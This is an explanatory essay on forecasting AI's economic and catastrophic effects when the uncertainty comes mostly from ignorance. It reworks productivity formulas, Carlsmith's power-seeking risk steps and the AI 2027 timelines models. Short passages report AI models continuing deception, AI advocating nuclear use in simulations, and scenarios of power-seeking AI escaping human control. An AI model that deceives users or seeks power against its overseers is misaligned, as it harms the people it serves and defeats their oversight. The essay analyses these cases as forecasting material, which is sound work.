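# Forecasting the effects of AI when the uncertainty is ignorance, not chance

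## Chance, ignorance, and why AI forecasts contain mostly ignorance

Economists, AI researchers and professional forecasters publish estimates of how AI will affect jobs, economic growth and human safety. Most give probabilities or ranges, and their estimates often differ widely. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cites a study in which one group of forecasters put the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.001 and another group put it at 0.25, 250 times higher.

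Uncertainty about an outcome can come from chance or from ignorance. Chance is variation that would remain even if people fully understood the process, as with a fair die. Ignorance is a lack of knowledge, which better evidence or theory could reduce. Researchers call the first kind of uncertainty "aleatory" and the second "epistemic."

Two coins show the difference between chance and ignorance. One is known to be fair. The other comes from a bag of trick coins, and it may land heads every time, never, or at any rate in between. A sensible person would give a 50% probability of heads on the next toss of either coin. For the fair coin, 50% is the rate at which it lands heads, but for the trick coin it reflects the person's ignorance, since they have no more reason to expect heads than tails.

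Both coins start with a 50% probability of heads, but tossing them changes only the trick coin's probability. If a person begins by treating every possible bias of the trick coin as equally likely, then after eight heads in ten tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is still 50% for the fair coin but 75% for the trick coin (heads plus one, divided by tosses plus two). Before any toss, the probability of ten heads in a row is 1 in 1,024 for the fair coin and 1 in 11 for the trick coin, because each head makes it more likely that the trick coin is biased toward heads.

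The person's 50% is a subjective probability, a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly someone expects something, given what that person knows. Describing the person's opinion about the coin's bias takes a probability distribution, which spreads probability over all the values a quantity might have. The 5th percentile of a distribution is the value with 5% of the probability below it. For the untossed trick coin, the 5th and 95th percentiles are biases of 5% and 95%. After a hundred tosses with fifty heads, they are about 42% and 58%. The person now knows far more about the coin, but the probability of heads on the next toss is still 50%.

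Calibration, the usual test of a forecaster, does not show whether a probability reflects chance or ignorance. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 70% of the events she gives a 70% chance happen, and likewise for other probabilities. Suppose she tosses a different trick coin each time, drawn from a bag in which the biases toward heads and tails balance out. If she gives heads a 50% chance on every toss, she will be well calibrated without knowing which way any coin is biased. Measuring calibration also requires many forecasts with known outcomes, which nobody will ever have for human extinction.

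The hundred tosses add what the economist John Maynard Keynes, in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), called the weight of an argument, meaning the amount of relevant evidence behind a probability, as distinct from how high the probability is. New evidence may raise or lower a probability, but it always adds weight. Keynes wrote, metaphorically, that weight measures the sum of the favourable and unfavourable evidence and probability the difference. He illustrated the idea with two urns, one holding black and white balls in equal numbers and the other holding them in unknown proportions. The probability of drawing white is one half from either urn, but the weight is greater for the first. Daniel Ellsberg later built a famous betting experiment on such a pair.

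More weight can come with a wider range. Keynes imagined someone who thinks a quantity may be anything from 5 to 9, then learns that it must be 5, 8 or 9. That person has more evidence but may have a wider spread of likely values. So if the range of an AI forecast grows from one year to the next, the later forecast may well be the better informed. Keynes doubted that weight had much practical significance. He could not think of a clear case in which it ought to change a decision, and he saw no principle for when to stop gathering evidence and act.

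### Where the line between chance and ignorance runs

Some uncertainty seems to be purely chance or purely ignorance. *Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in machine learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2021) compares a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means "head" or "tail". Someone who knows no Swahili may give 50% odds in both cases, but only the Swahili question can be answered by looking it up.

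Yet even the coin toss is a matter of chance only to someone ignorant of its physics. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that anyone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict how it lands with better than 50% accuracy. *Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009), the classic statement of this point, from structural engineering, defines an uncertainty as epistemic if the modeler sees a way to reduce it by gathering data or refining the model, and as aleatory if the modeler sees none. The classification therefore depends on the model and its user, and a richer model can change it.

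Deception by AI models is a similar case to the coin. Lohn cites evidence that models that have deceived continue the deception 85% of the time. A forecaster who uses only that rate treats whether a given model will continue as chance. For a researcher who could understand the model's internal workings well enough to tell which case it was, much of that uncertainty would be ignorance.

Machine learning researchers use the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" inconsistently. Their research concerns the predictions that AI models make, such as labels for images, rather than forecasts about AI, but the confusion is instructive. Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, found that one popular account uses each term for several different quantities. Researchers have used "aleatoric", for example, both for noise in the data and for whatever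 uncertainty in a prediction would remain after unlimited data. The paper describes a program that watches tosses of a fair coin and estimates the coin's bias. The randomness in the program's data grows with every toss, but the second quantity is zero, because the program's uncertainty about the bias shrinks towards zero as it sees more tosses.

"Epistemic" is also used with conflicting definitions. Suppose a person has established that a coin has either two heads or two tails. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, an essay on the blog of the machine-learning conference ICLR, works through an equivalent case. If ignorance means disagreement among the remaining explanations, it is at its maximum, since one predicts heads for certain and the other tails. Another definition measures ignorance by how many explanations remain, and with only two left, it is close to zero.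 The essay also reports a test by Mucsányi and colleagues of twelve methods that output separate estimates of chance and ignorance. The two estimates had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, where 1 would mean that they put every case in the same order, so the methods were not measuring two separate things.

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, showed that when a model is systematically wrong, common methods for measuring uncertainty overstate chance and understate ignorance, because they count the model's own errors as randomness in the world. Forecasters can make the same mistake. An economist who fits the wrong equation to employment data may attribute its errors to chance when they come from a gap in understanding.

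The distinction between chance and ignorance matters when people can wait or gather more information before deciding, because they need to know whether there is anything to find out. Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede that someone who must decide at once may have no use for it, since a 50% probability is the same number whatever its source. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen give another reason to keep the distinction, which they consider more important. Ignorance can make otherwise independent events dependent on each other, as in the trick coin's long runs. For example, suppose a thousand hospitals use the same AI diagnostic system, and each has a 1% probability of a serious failure this year. If the failures are independent chances, about ten hospitals will have one. If the 1% is instead the probability that the system has a hidden flaw that would cause failures everywhere, then most likely no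 hospital will have a failure, but there is a 1% probability that all thousand will. The expected number of failures is ten either way, but a health ministry would prepare quite differently for the two cases.

The essay on the ICLR blog criticizes the words but does not recommend abolishing them either. It recommends that people who use them say exactly what they mean. For a forecast about AI, that means saying what further knowledge would narrow the range, and in which model of the problem.

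### Why past frequencies help so little

Where there are good records, people can estimate a probability with little understanding of the causes. An insurer does not need to know which houses have bad wiring if the share of houses that burn each year is steady. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the American economist Frank Knight (1921) used "risk" only for situations where the distribution of outcomes across a group of similar cases is known, through calculation or from statistics. He used "uncertainty" for situations too unusual to belong to any such group. Knight's distinction differs slightly from the one between chance and ignorance. An inspector might have found the causes of a house fire beforehand, so the insurer is ignorant of a great deal, but the fire is still a risk in Knight's sense because the insurer can count fires across thousands of houses.

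Knight's example of uncertainty is a manufacturer deciding whether to expand his factory. He can calculate parts of the answer, but there aren't enough similar past cases to tabulate. He makes an estimate anyway, then estimates how far to trust it, and his decision depends on both. Knight thought every case could be compared with others to some degree, and he described gradations between insurable hazards and unique judgments.

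The uncertainty in forecasts of AI's largest effects is mostly ignorance, not chance. Lohn contrasts AI catastrophes with cyberattacks, which are common enough for analysts to collect statistics and trace chains of causes. AI catastrophes have no history of repeated events, so he concludes that ignorance will remain the dominant form of uncertainty for some time.

Laplace's law of succession, the rule that took the trick coin to 75%, gives a probability even for an event that has never happened, but the record contributes little to the result. There has been no AI catastrophe on the scale that worries forecasters. Counting from 1956, when AI became a research field, there have been seventy years without one, and the rule gives a 1 in 72 chance of one in the next year, or 1.4%. Counting from the release of ChatGPT at the end of 2022, there have been four, and the rule gives 1 in 6, or 17%.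 Since the record is the same in both calculations, the twelvefold gap comes entirely from a decision about which years resemble the next one, and nobody knows which years do.

Comparing AI with other events raises the same difficulty. According to Lohn, the forecasters who gave 0.25 were swayed by the precedent of more intelligent species driving less intelligent ones to extinction, while those who gave 0.001 felt that sweeping changes tend to be slow. Both groups have a precedent, and we can't tell from history which set of cases AI belongs to. Forecasts of jobs and growth have more to draw on, because there are statistics from earlier technologies that changed both. How far those statistics apply depends on whether AI will affect the economy as earlier machines did, and judging that again requires an understanding of AI.

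The 250-fold gap is some evidence that ignorance dominates, because people who understand a die do not differ by a factor of 250 about the odds of a six. Lohn suspects that part of the gap arises because some experts answer "how likely is it?" and others answer "how strong is the evidence for it?". He proposes reporting two more measures alongside the probability. Belief is the strength of the evidence for an outcome, and Plausibility is what remains after subtracting the evidence against it. Chance also affects the outcome, since an accident may or may not coincide with a political crisis, but knowing the exact odds of such coincidences would do little to bring the two groups' estimates closer.

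### Four kinds of ignorance

"Ignorance" covers several kinds of gaps in knowledge, which have different remedies. The simplest is a fact about the present that the forecaster does not know. Fox and Ulkumen (2011) illustrate this with the American raid on Osama bin Laden's compound. The planners did not know whether he was inside, although that was already settled, while the success of the raid was closer to chance. Similarly, the conditions under which an AI model now in use would begin to deceive its users are a fact about that model today, which better tests could uncover.

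Parameter uncertainty means not knowing the right value of a quantity inside a model. A very simple model of AI's effect on production costs multiplies the share of work that AI takes over by the saving on that work. If, to use invented figures, the share is between 5% and 20% and the saving is between 10% and 40%, total costs fall by between 0.5% and 8%. Surveys and trials can narrow both ranges, and everyone who accepts the model can agree on what to measure.

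They may not accept the model. Structural uncertainty is not knowing whether a model has the right parts and relations. The small cost model leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, and changing the values for share or saving cannot add it. Lohn describes a safety study with a similar limit. AI models advocated using tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of its simulated crises, but the simulations had two opposing powers, as in the period from 1958 to 1962, and today's world has more. Running the simulation another thousand times would make the 95% estimate more precise, but it would not show what happens with five powers or how far human leaders would follow the advice.

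Finally, there are possibilities that nobody has listed. Knight allowed for these too, as occurrences "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that they hardly count as errors of judgment. An economist writing about office work in 2012 could have carefully assessed every technology on her list and still have left out a general text predictor that drafts letters, computer programs and legal summaries. If her probabilities for the listed outcomes had added up to 100%, she would have given the text predictor a probability of zero. She could have assigned 10% to "something else", but she would have had little basis for that number, except perhaps how often similar earlier lists had turned out to be incomplete.

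## Building an estimate from uncertain parts

Forecasters often split a hard question into factors, give each factor a range, and combine the ranges into an estimate. The simple cost model above did this with two invented ranges. The economist Daron Acemoglu used a longer version to estimate how much AI will add to American productivity in ten years. The French economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put different numbers into his formula and got an answer almost ten times higher.

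### One formula, two answers

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, starts from a version of Hulten's theorem. If costs fall a little in one part of the economy, total productivity rises by the saving multiplied by that part's share of output. Productivity here means total factor productivity, which measures how much an economy produces from a given amount of labor and capital. The formula therefore needs the share of the economy's tasks that AI will affect and the average saving on those tasks. Each of these splits in two:

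gain over ten years = exposed share × profitable share × labor saving × labor's share of value

The exposed share is the part of GDP that comes from tasks AI could do or speed up. Acemoglu took 19.9% from a study of language models. The profitable share is the part of those tasks where using AI would pay for itself, and he took 23% from a study of computer vision. He used an average labor saving of 27% from two experiments, and labor accounts for 57% of the value of exposed work. Multiplying the four numbers gives 0.0070, a gain of 0.7% over ten years or 0.07 percentage points a year. In a later draft, Acemoglu put labor's share at 53.5%, which lowers the ten-year gain to 0.66%.

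Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, kept the formula and the 57% but returned to the literature for the other three inputs. They found estimates of the exposed share from 18.5% to 68%. For the profitable share, they started from the same 23% and allowed for cheaper computing. AI would pay for itself in about 50% of exposed tasks within ten years if costs fall by 22% a year, and in about 80% if costs halve every year. Acemoglu's 27% saving was the average of a 40% gain for analysts and a 14% gain for customer service staff in their first month with an AI assistant. Aghion and Bunel used the 25% that the customer service staff reached later, added an experiment in which programmers gained 55.8%, and got an average of 40%.

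| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel, low | Baseline | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed share | 19.9% | 18.5% | 60% | 68% |
| Profitable share | 23% | 23% | 50% | 80% |
| Labor saving | 27% | 27% | 40% | 40% |
| Labor's share of value | 57% | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| Added growth, percentage points a year | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.68 | 1.24 |

The highest result is nineteen times the lowest, but both ends are unlikely because each occurs only when every input is at its extreme. Monte Carlo simulation shows how the results are distributed between them. A computer draws a value for each input from its range, multiplies the values, stores the result, and repeats this thousands of times. Sorting the stored results gives the percentiles.

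Aghion and Bunel did not run a simulation, but their ranges can be used to run one. If every value within a range is equally likely and the inputs are independent, half of the results fall below 0.39 percentage points a year, and 90% fall between 0.15 and 0.82. They call 0.68 their median estimate, yet about 87% of the simulated results are lower. The 0.68 comes from a baseline scenario that combines the highest saving in their range with an exposed share near the top of its range. Someone who thinks high values are more likely than low ones could defend that estimate.

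A sensitivity analysis shows which inputs affect the result most. The simplest kind changes one input at a time. Replacing Acemoglu's exposed share with the baseline value triples the estimate. Doing the same for the profitable share multiplies it by 2.2, and for the saving by 1.5. The exposed share also matters most in the simulation, where it accounts for a little under half of the variance. The profitable share accounts for nearly as much, and the saving for only about 5%. Another experiment on how much faster chatbots make office workers would therefore narrow the forecast very little.

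The ranking of the inputs can change with the starting point. With the other inputs held at their baseline values, the estimate goes from 0.21 to 0.78 across the full range of the exposed share, and from 0.31 to 1.09 across the full range of the profitable share. The profitable share now seems to matter more because its baseline value is further from the top of its range.

More data will not necessarily narrow the range of estimates for the exposed share either, because much of the apparent uncertainty comes from studies measuring different quantities. The studies that found about 20% looked at the tasks that make up each job, while the study that found 60% or more looked at the abilities that workers need. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025), which uses Acemoglu's framework, instead counts a job as exposed if AI could automate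 at least half of its activities. The profitable share is easier to learn about, since anyone can track the cost of computing and how many firms adopt AI.

### Why multiplying best guesses misleads

Acemoglu multiplied together a single best guess for each factor. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) showed how badly this can go wrong. They asked why nobody has found signs of other civilizations in a galaxy with so many stars.

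Sandberg, Drexler and Ord give a toy example in which nine things must go right before a star has a civilization. The probability of each is between 0 and 0.2, and nothing more is known about it. The best guess for each is 0.1, so the best guess for all nine together is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilizations, with less than a 1 in 10^43 chance of having none. But when they drew each probability at random from its range, the galaxy was empty about 21% of the time.

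The difference arises because a low factor can shrink the product more than a high factor can raise it. No factor can be more than twice its best guess, but a factor can easily be a tenth of it, which divides the product by ten. The average number of civilizations is still 100, because the average of a product of independent factors equals the product of their averages. But a small number of crowded galaxies account for most of that average, and the median galaxy has only about nine civilizations.

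So multiplying the averages of independent factors gives the correct average for their product, but not the probability of other results. A finance ministry that wants the average effect of AI on growth could multiply the midpoints of Aghion and Bunel's ranges, which gives 0.43 percentage points a year. To know how likely AI is to add more than one point a year, the ministry needs the whole distribution. In the simulation above, slightly under 1% of the results are that high.

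### Multiplying probabilities of catastrophe

The best-known estimate of AI catastrophe built this way is by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He asked how likely it was that AI systems seeking power against their designers' wishes would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He gave a probability to each of six premises, assuming in each case that the earlier ones were true:

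1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan, understand their situation strategically and have advanced capabilities: 65%.
2. People have strong incentives to build and use them: 80%.
3. Systems that do not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to use: 40%.
4. Some systems in use seek power in unintended and high-impact ways: 65%.
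5. This grows until humanity permanently loses control: 40%.
6. The loss of control is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%, but he did not publish new values for the six premises, so readers cannot tell which ones changed.

Bates (2022), in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, applied the method of Sandberg, Drexler and Ord to a slightly changed version of Carlsmith's list. Bates, a health economist, surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk. The survey took the invention of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities, as given. It had no 2070 deadline, and it excluded catastrophes that people deliberately cause with AI. The respondents' average answers for the six steps were 97.2%, 72.8%, 62.5%, 85.1%, 57.0% and 87.2%, which multiply to 18.7%.

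Bates then ran 5,000 simulations. In each one, the computer picked one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps and multiplied the six answers. About half of the simulations gave a risk below 3%, while around 5% gave a risk of 50% or more. From this, Bates concluded that the risk of this kind of catastrophe is probably low, and gave a best estimate of 1.6%.

The 1.6% depends on an unusual kind of average, the geometric mean of odds. A simple average of the same simulations is about 9.6%. Suppose a person thinks the risk is equally likely to be 50% or 0.01%. That person should expect a catastrophe about 25% of the time, because the risk is 50% in half of the cases. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 1%, and anyone who offered bets at those odds should expect to lose money. Forecasters have reasons to use geometric means when they combine several people's opinions about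 a single question, because a person who says 0.01% may know something that a person who says 1% does not. Bates, however, presents the simulations as possible worlds with different levels of risk, so the simple average is the right one to use.

The comparison with empty galaxies also fails here. The average number of civilizations can be 100 even when there is a large probability of none, because some galaxies could have thousands. A catastrophe either happens or doesn't, so averaging the possible risks already gives the probability that it happens.

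The drop from 18.7% to 9.6% comes from how the answers were averaged, not from uncertainty about the steps. The 18.7% estimate uses geometric means of odds for the six steps, which give extra weight to answers very close to 100%. The simulation draws the six answers independently, so its average must equal the product of their simple averages, apart from sampling error.

The spread of results is still useful, and Bates cared more about it than about the 1.6%. If the risk is either very low or very high, it is more useful to find out which than to prepare for something in between. By Bates's analysis, learning more about the fifth step would help most with this. The self-described experts also differed most from the full group on that step, with an average of 75.9% against 57.0%. But the simulated worlds are mixtures of survey answers, so their spread measures how much 42 people disagreed.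 If all 42 had shared the same mistaken view, the spread would have been small and the forecast no more accurate.

### Factors that move together

Both simulations drew each factor independently, but high values of the factors in Aghion and Bunel's formula are likely to occur together, as are low ones. Cheaper computing would make AI profitable in more tasks, and better AI would probably raise both the exposed share and the saving.

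In the extreme case, all three inputs always fall at the same point in their ranges. Although each input's own range is unchanged, the 90% range for the estimate widens from 0.15–0.82 to 0.09–1.13 percentage points a year, and the average rises from 0.43 to 0.50. The probability that AI adds more than one point a year rises from slightly under 1% to about 12%. A forecaster who assumes independence without checking it can therefore get the middle of the distribution nearly right but underestimate the probability of a large effect by a factor of more than ten.

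Assuming independence can change the average of a catastrophe estimate just as much. If an optimist gives each of six steps a 20% probability and a pessimist gives each 90%, the optimist's product is less than 0.01% and the pessimist's is 53%, so their average is about 27%. Picking one of the two at random for each step gives an average of 2.8%, because almost every simulation includes some of the optimist's answers. This method treats the steps as independent, but if the pessimist turned out to be right about the first three, most people would trust the pessimist more on the fourth.

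In Bates's survey, multiplying each respondent's own six answers and then averaging the results gives about 17%, compared with 9.6% when answers from different respondents are mixed. Bates acknowledged that mixing answers works badly when the factors are correlated, but judged the correlations in the survey too weak to overturn the conclusion, even though they nearly double the average.

Sampling related inputs together would fix this if anyone knew how closely they were related. The survey shows whether people who are optimistic about one step are also optimistic about the others, but not whether the steps depend on each other in reality, for instance whether an AI that is hard to make safe would also be hard to stop.

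### Routes that the formula leaves out

Multiplying the probabilities of a series of steps gives the risk of reaching the outcome by that one route, and treats every other case as safe. The third step in Bates's survey is that nobody deliberately gives the AI a catastrophic task. Its average probability was 62.5%, so in the remaining 37.5% of cases somebody does. The calculation counts those cases as safe, which is correct when estimating only the risk of AI escaping control. The resulting 1.6% is not the total risk from AI, because it leaves out deliberate misuse, which the respondents thought quite likely.

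There may also be more than one AGI, but Bates notes that the model assumes only one. If ten companies each built an AGI, and each AGI had an independent 2% probability of causing a catastrophe, the probability of at least one catastrophe would be about 18%.

Splitting a path into more steps tends to lower the estimate, because every added step reduces the product unless its probability is exactly 100%, and people seldom give answers that high. When the respondents estimated the whole probability directly, their average was 23.2%, compared with 18.7% from their separate steps. Among the experts, the direct figure was 39.1% and the product was 29.6%. A forecaster who finds such a gap should look for missing routes or for a single step described twice, though the gap alone does not show which estimate is better.

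*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly objects that Acemoglu claims to cover all of AI's macroeconomic effects but leaves out the most important channels. Aghion and Bunel say that their figures leave out AI's help in producing new ideas. Automating existing tasks raises growth only until every firm has adopted the technology, whereas faster research could raise it permanently. They say the figures also leave out the risk that the few large companies controlling the data and computing power AI needs will use that position to keep out competitors and slow growth.

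### When the structure is wrong

Hulten's theorem is about small changes, so it gives little guidance on an economy in which AI does most of the work. *AI 2027* is a well-documented example of a forecast whose structure critics attacked.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed scenario of the arrival of superhuman AI. For its dates, it drew on a timelines model that estimated when AI would match the best programmers at an AI company while working faster and more cheaply. Part of that model extended the trend in "time horizons", the length of tasks that an AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take a human expert. Time horizons had been doubling every few months. In some of the simulations each doubling took the same time, while in others each took 10% less time than the one before.

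If the time horizon's first doubling takes 5 months and each later one takes 10% less, infinitely many doublings take only 50 months. The time horizon therefore becomes infinite on a fixed date, almost regardless of where it starts. A goal ten doublings away takes 33 months to reach. If today's time horizon were a thousand times shorter, the goal would be twenty doublings away and take 44 months, a delay of less than a year. With constant 5-month doublings, the same change would add more than four years.

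In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), the blogger titotal argued that the models' accelerating curve had little theoretical support and did not match the past record when extended backward. Simulating over ranges of inputs could not reveal the problem, because the curve gave similar dates for most of them. The narrow spread of dates came from the choice of equation, though it could be mistaken for knowledge.

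Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, replied that some of the criticisms were right, and the team corrected the model. He defended the accelerating curve, arguing that an AI that can do everything a human can has no limit on the length of its tasks, so at some point the time horizon has to grow faster than any constant doubling. In July 2025, partly because of the corrections, he moved his median date for AI that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive work to 2033.

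The AI Futures Project replaced its timelines model around the end of 2025 with the AI Futures Model. The new model includes a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, which a product of probabilities cannot represent. The added structure also makes the model more complex. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, counts 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model and 8 in METR's alternative. One of the 33 sets how quickly the doubling times shrink, and changing it could move the arrival of the "automated coder" from 2028 to 2049. An automated coder is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecast still depended heavily on this parameter, which titotal had questioned, but it was now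 an explicit input, so people could see how much it affected the result.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reduced this dependence in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* by adding two other ways to estimate when the automated coder would arrive. One uses the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which they prefer, uses "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies.

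Their simplest version of the uplift method has only three inputs. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the three, thought in August that AI was making programmers twice as fast, that the gain (the speed-up minus 1) was doubling every 5 months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20. On these estimates, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder arrives around May 2028. Raising the target from 20 to 32 delays it by less than four months. If the doubling time is 3.5 months instead of 5, it arrives in late 2027. If today's speed-up is only 1.04, which Kokotajlo regarded as roughly the lowest possible value, it arrives in the spring of 2030.

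In this version, much of the uncertainty about the future comes from ignorance about the present, such as how much AI already speeds up work. An experiment by METR found speed-ups by a factor of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an April survey, employees of the AI company Anthropic reported an average speed-up by a factor of 4, which may well be an overestimate. A better measurement could have moved the forecast by a year or more without any new theory of AI progress.

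In early November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's AI research was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had assigned a probability of less than 4% to a speed-up that large by November.

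The authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. At that point a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the best human researchers without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. When Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7, the median date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027.

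Keeping only the matching simulations assumes that the model was right and that the world followed one of its less likely paths. But the model gave this outcome less than a 4% chance, so its structure may be wrong, and if it is, the few matching runs deserve little trust. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the miss but reached no firm conclusion. They also used several simpler extrapolations, most of which put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028, so the new forecast does not depend on the filtered simulations alone.

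Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, disputes another part of the structure. The AI Futures Model treats the step from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that beats experts in every field as one more milestone of AI research. People who expect slower progress often think this step depends on other things, such as collecting data in fields outside AI. METR's estimate concerns research at an AI company and isn't evidence about that step, so someone can accept every number in the METR report and still reject the forecast that AI will beat experts in every field by the end of 2027.

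Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the feedback loop into parts. More capable AI does more research work, which increases the total research effort, which leads to more capable AI. For AI progress to keep accelerating on a fixed supply of computing power, every link has to be strong enough. Davidson thinks the METR report is strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. Even without multiplying anything, splitting an estimate into parts shows which part the evidence is about.

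### Averaging over several models

A forecaster who can't tell which of several models is right can give each a weight and average their probabilities accordingly. In a simulation, the computer picks a model according to the weights, then draws that model's inputs. The result includes both parameter uncertainty and structural uncertainty, though the structural part covers only the models on the list.

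Aghion and Bunel's note uses the task formula and also compares AI with earlier technologies. If AI does for productivity what electricity did in Europe in the 1920s, it will add 1.3 percentage points a year, and if it resembles the American digital boom around 2000, it will add 0.8. Suppose a forecaster gives half the weight to the task formula, where slightly under 1% of the simulated results exceed one point, and half to history, where one of the two precedents does. The probability of more than one point is then about 25%. With 80% of the weight on the formula and 20% on history, it is about 11%. The choice of weights affects the estimate more than anything inside the task formula, and the weights can't be taken from any data set.

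Published productivity forecasts also differ mainly because their models differ. Haskel and Corrado cite estimates of AI's annual contribution to labor productivity growth that range from 0.12 to 3.5 percentage points. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) attribute the variation across recent studies to the choice of modeling framework and assumptions. *Miracle or Myth?*, an OECD paper that models how gains in one industry spread to others, estimates 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points of total factor productivity growth. Averaging 0.12 and 3.5 gives 1.8, which may be unlikely under either of the models that produced those two estimates. Reporting both results and their weights is more informative than reporting only the average.

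Averaging models reduces the errors that differ between them, but not the errors they share. In August 2026 the three methods in the AI Futures Model gave similar dates for the automated coder. Kokotajlo was struck that they had agreed "independently", and became somewhat more confident. But the same people had chosen the inputs for all three methods, which also used the same projections of computing power and research. The AI Futures Project conceded that its members might have been subconsciously biased toward confirming their existing views, and three months later the speed-up in AI research surprised them all.

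People can also keep disagreeing while using the same model. When a reader asked what separated Kokotajlo's forecasts from Lifland's, the AI Futures Project first listed their estimates of the current doubling time, which were 4 months for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Another reader pointed out in August that the two men's median dates for AI that beats top experts had not converged over the years. Lifland agreed in the comments on the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this was "somewhat concerning".

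Weighting the available models doesn't account for models that nobody has built. The August forecasters therefore adjusted the output by hand. Brendan Halstead thought the model's 70% probability of an automated coder by January 2030 was overconfident and lowered it to 60%. He also lowered its figure for 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. Lifland moved his dates later to allow for unknown mistakes. He had done the same in 2025, when the *AI 2027* model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder and he chose 2030. By August he thought 2030 looked more accurate than the model's date, but the evidence in November pointed toward earlier dates than the model had given. Unknown mistakes can make a forecast too early or too late, so they are a better reason to widen its range than to shift it.

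## Stating ignorance with ranges, Belief and Plausibility

A forecaster who averages several models may have no good reason to prefer one set of weights to another. In the productivity example above, two sets of weights gave probabilities of about 11% and 25% that AI adds more than one percentage point a year. If she finds every weight in between reasonable, she can report the whole range, 11–25%. This is an imprecise probability, a range or set of probabilities used when the evidence does not single one out.

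The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares a set of probability distributions to a committee. Each member holds one distribution, and the whole committee represents one person's opinion. The lower probability of an event is the lowest that any member gives it, and the upper probability is the highest. An upper probability of 25% that AI adds more than one point is therefore the same as a lower probability of 75% that it doesn't.

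The statistician Peter Walley interpreted these numbers as prices, and De Cooman's *Imprecise probabilities* sets out this interpretation formally. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if AI adds more than one point a year. The forecaster with a range of 11–25% would buy the ticket for up to $11 and sell it for $25 or more. Between those prices she would do neither, whereas someone with a single probability of 18% would buy at any price below $18 and sell at any price above it.

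Being undecided is different from being indifferent. A person who is indifferent between the ticket and $18 in cash will prefer $19 to the ticket. The forecaster with the range may be unable to choose between the ticket and $15, and still unable to choose when the cash rises to $16.

A set of probabilities can contain information that separate ranges leave out. Ellsberg's best-known urn has 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the rest are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. The probability of red is 1/3, and the probabilities of blue and yellow each range from 0 to 2/3. Those two ranges don't show that the probabilities of blue and yellow must add up to 2/3. An economist who publishes separate ranges for "AI raises employment" and "AI lowers employment" may similarly leave out how the two probabilities are related.

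Forecasters still have to decide which probabilities to include in the set. Including every expert's opinion is the most cautious choice, but *Reliable Uncertain Evidence Modeling in Bayesian Networks by Credal Networks* (2018) points out that if one expert says nearly 0 and another nearly 1, the range covers almost everything, even when all the others give the same number. The ends of a range can also be falsely precise, because choosing exactly 11% and 25% needs as much justification as choosing 18% over 17%.

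For a quantity such as AI's contribution to growth, a forecaster can use a probability box. An ordinary distribution gives a single probability that the quantity is at most a given value, while a probability box gives a lower and an upper bound on that probability. The box contains every distribution that stays between the bounds (Cuzzolin, 2022, *The intersection probability*).

The two simulations of the growth formula, one with independent inputs and one with inputs that always moved together, can serve as the edges of a box. The probability of more than one point a year then ranges from slightly under 1% to about 12%, and the probability of 0.15 points or less from 5% to about 18%. A box that allowed every possible relation between the inputs would be wider.

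### Belief and Plausibility

An ordinary probability distribution divides 100% among the possible outcomes. Evidence theory, which Arthur Dempster began in 1967 and Glenn Shafer developed in a 1976 book, lets a person leave part of the 100% uncommitted. Belief and Plausibility, the two measures that Lohn wants forecasters to report, come from this theory.

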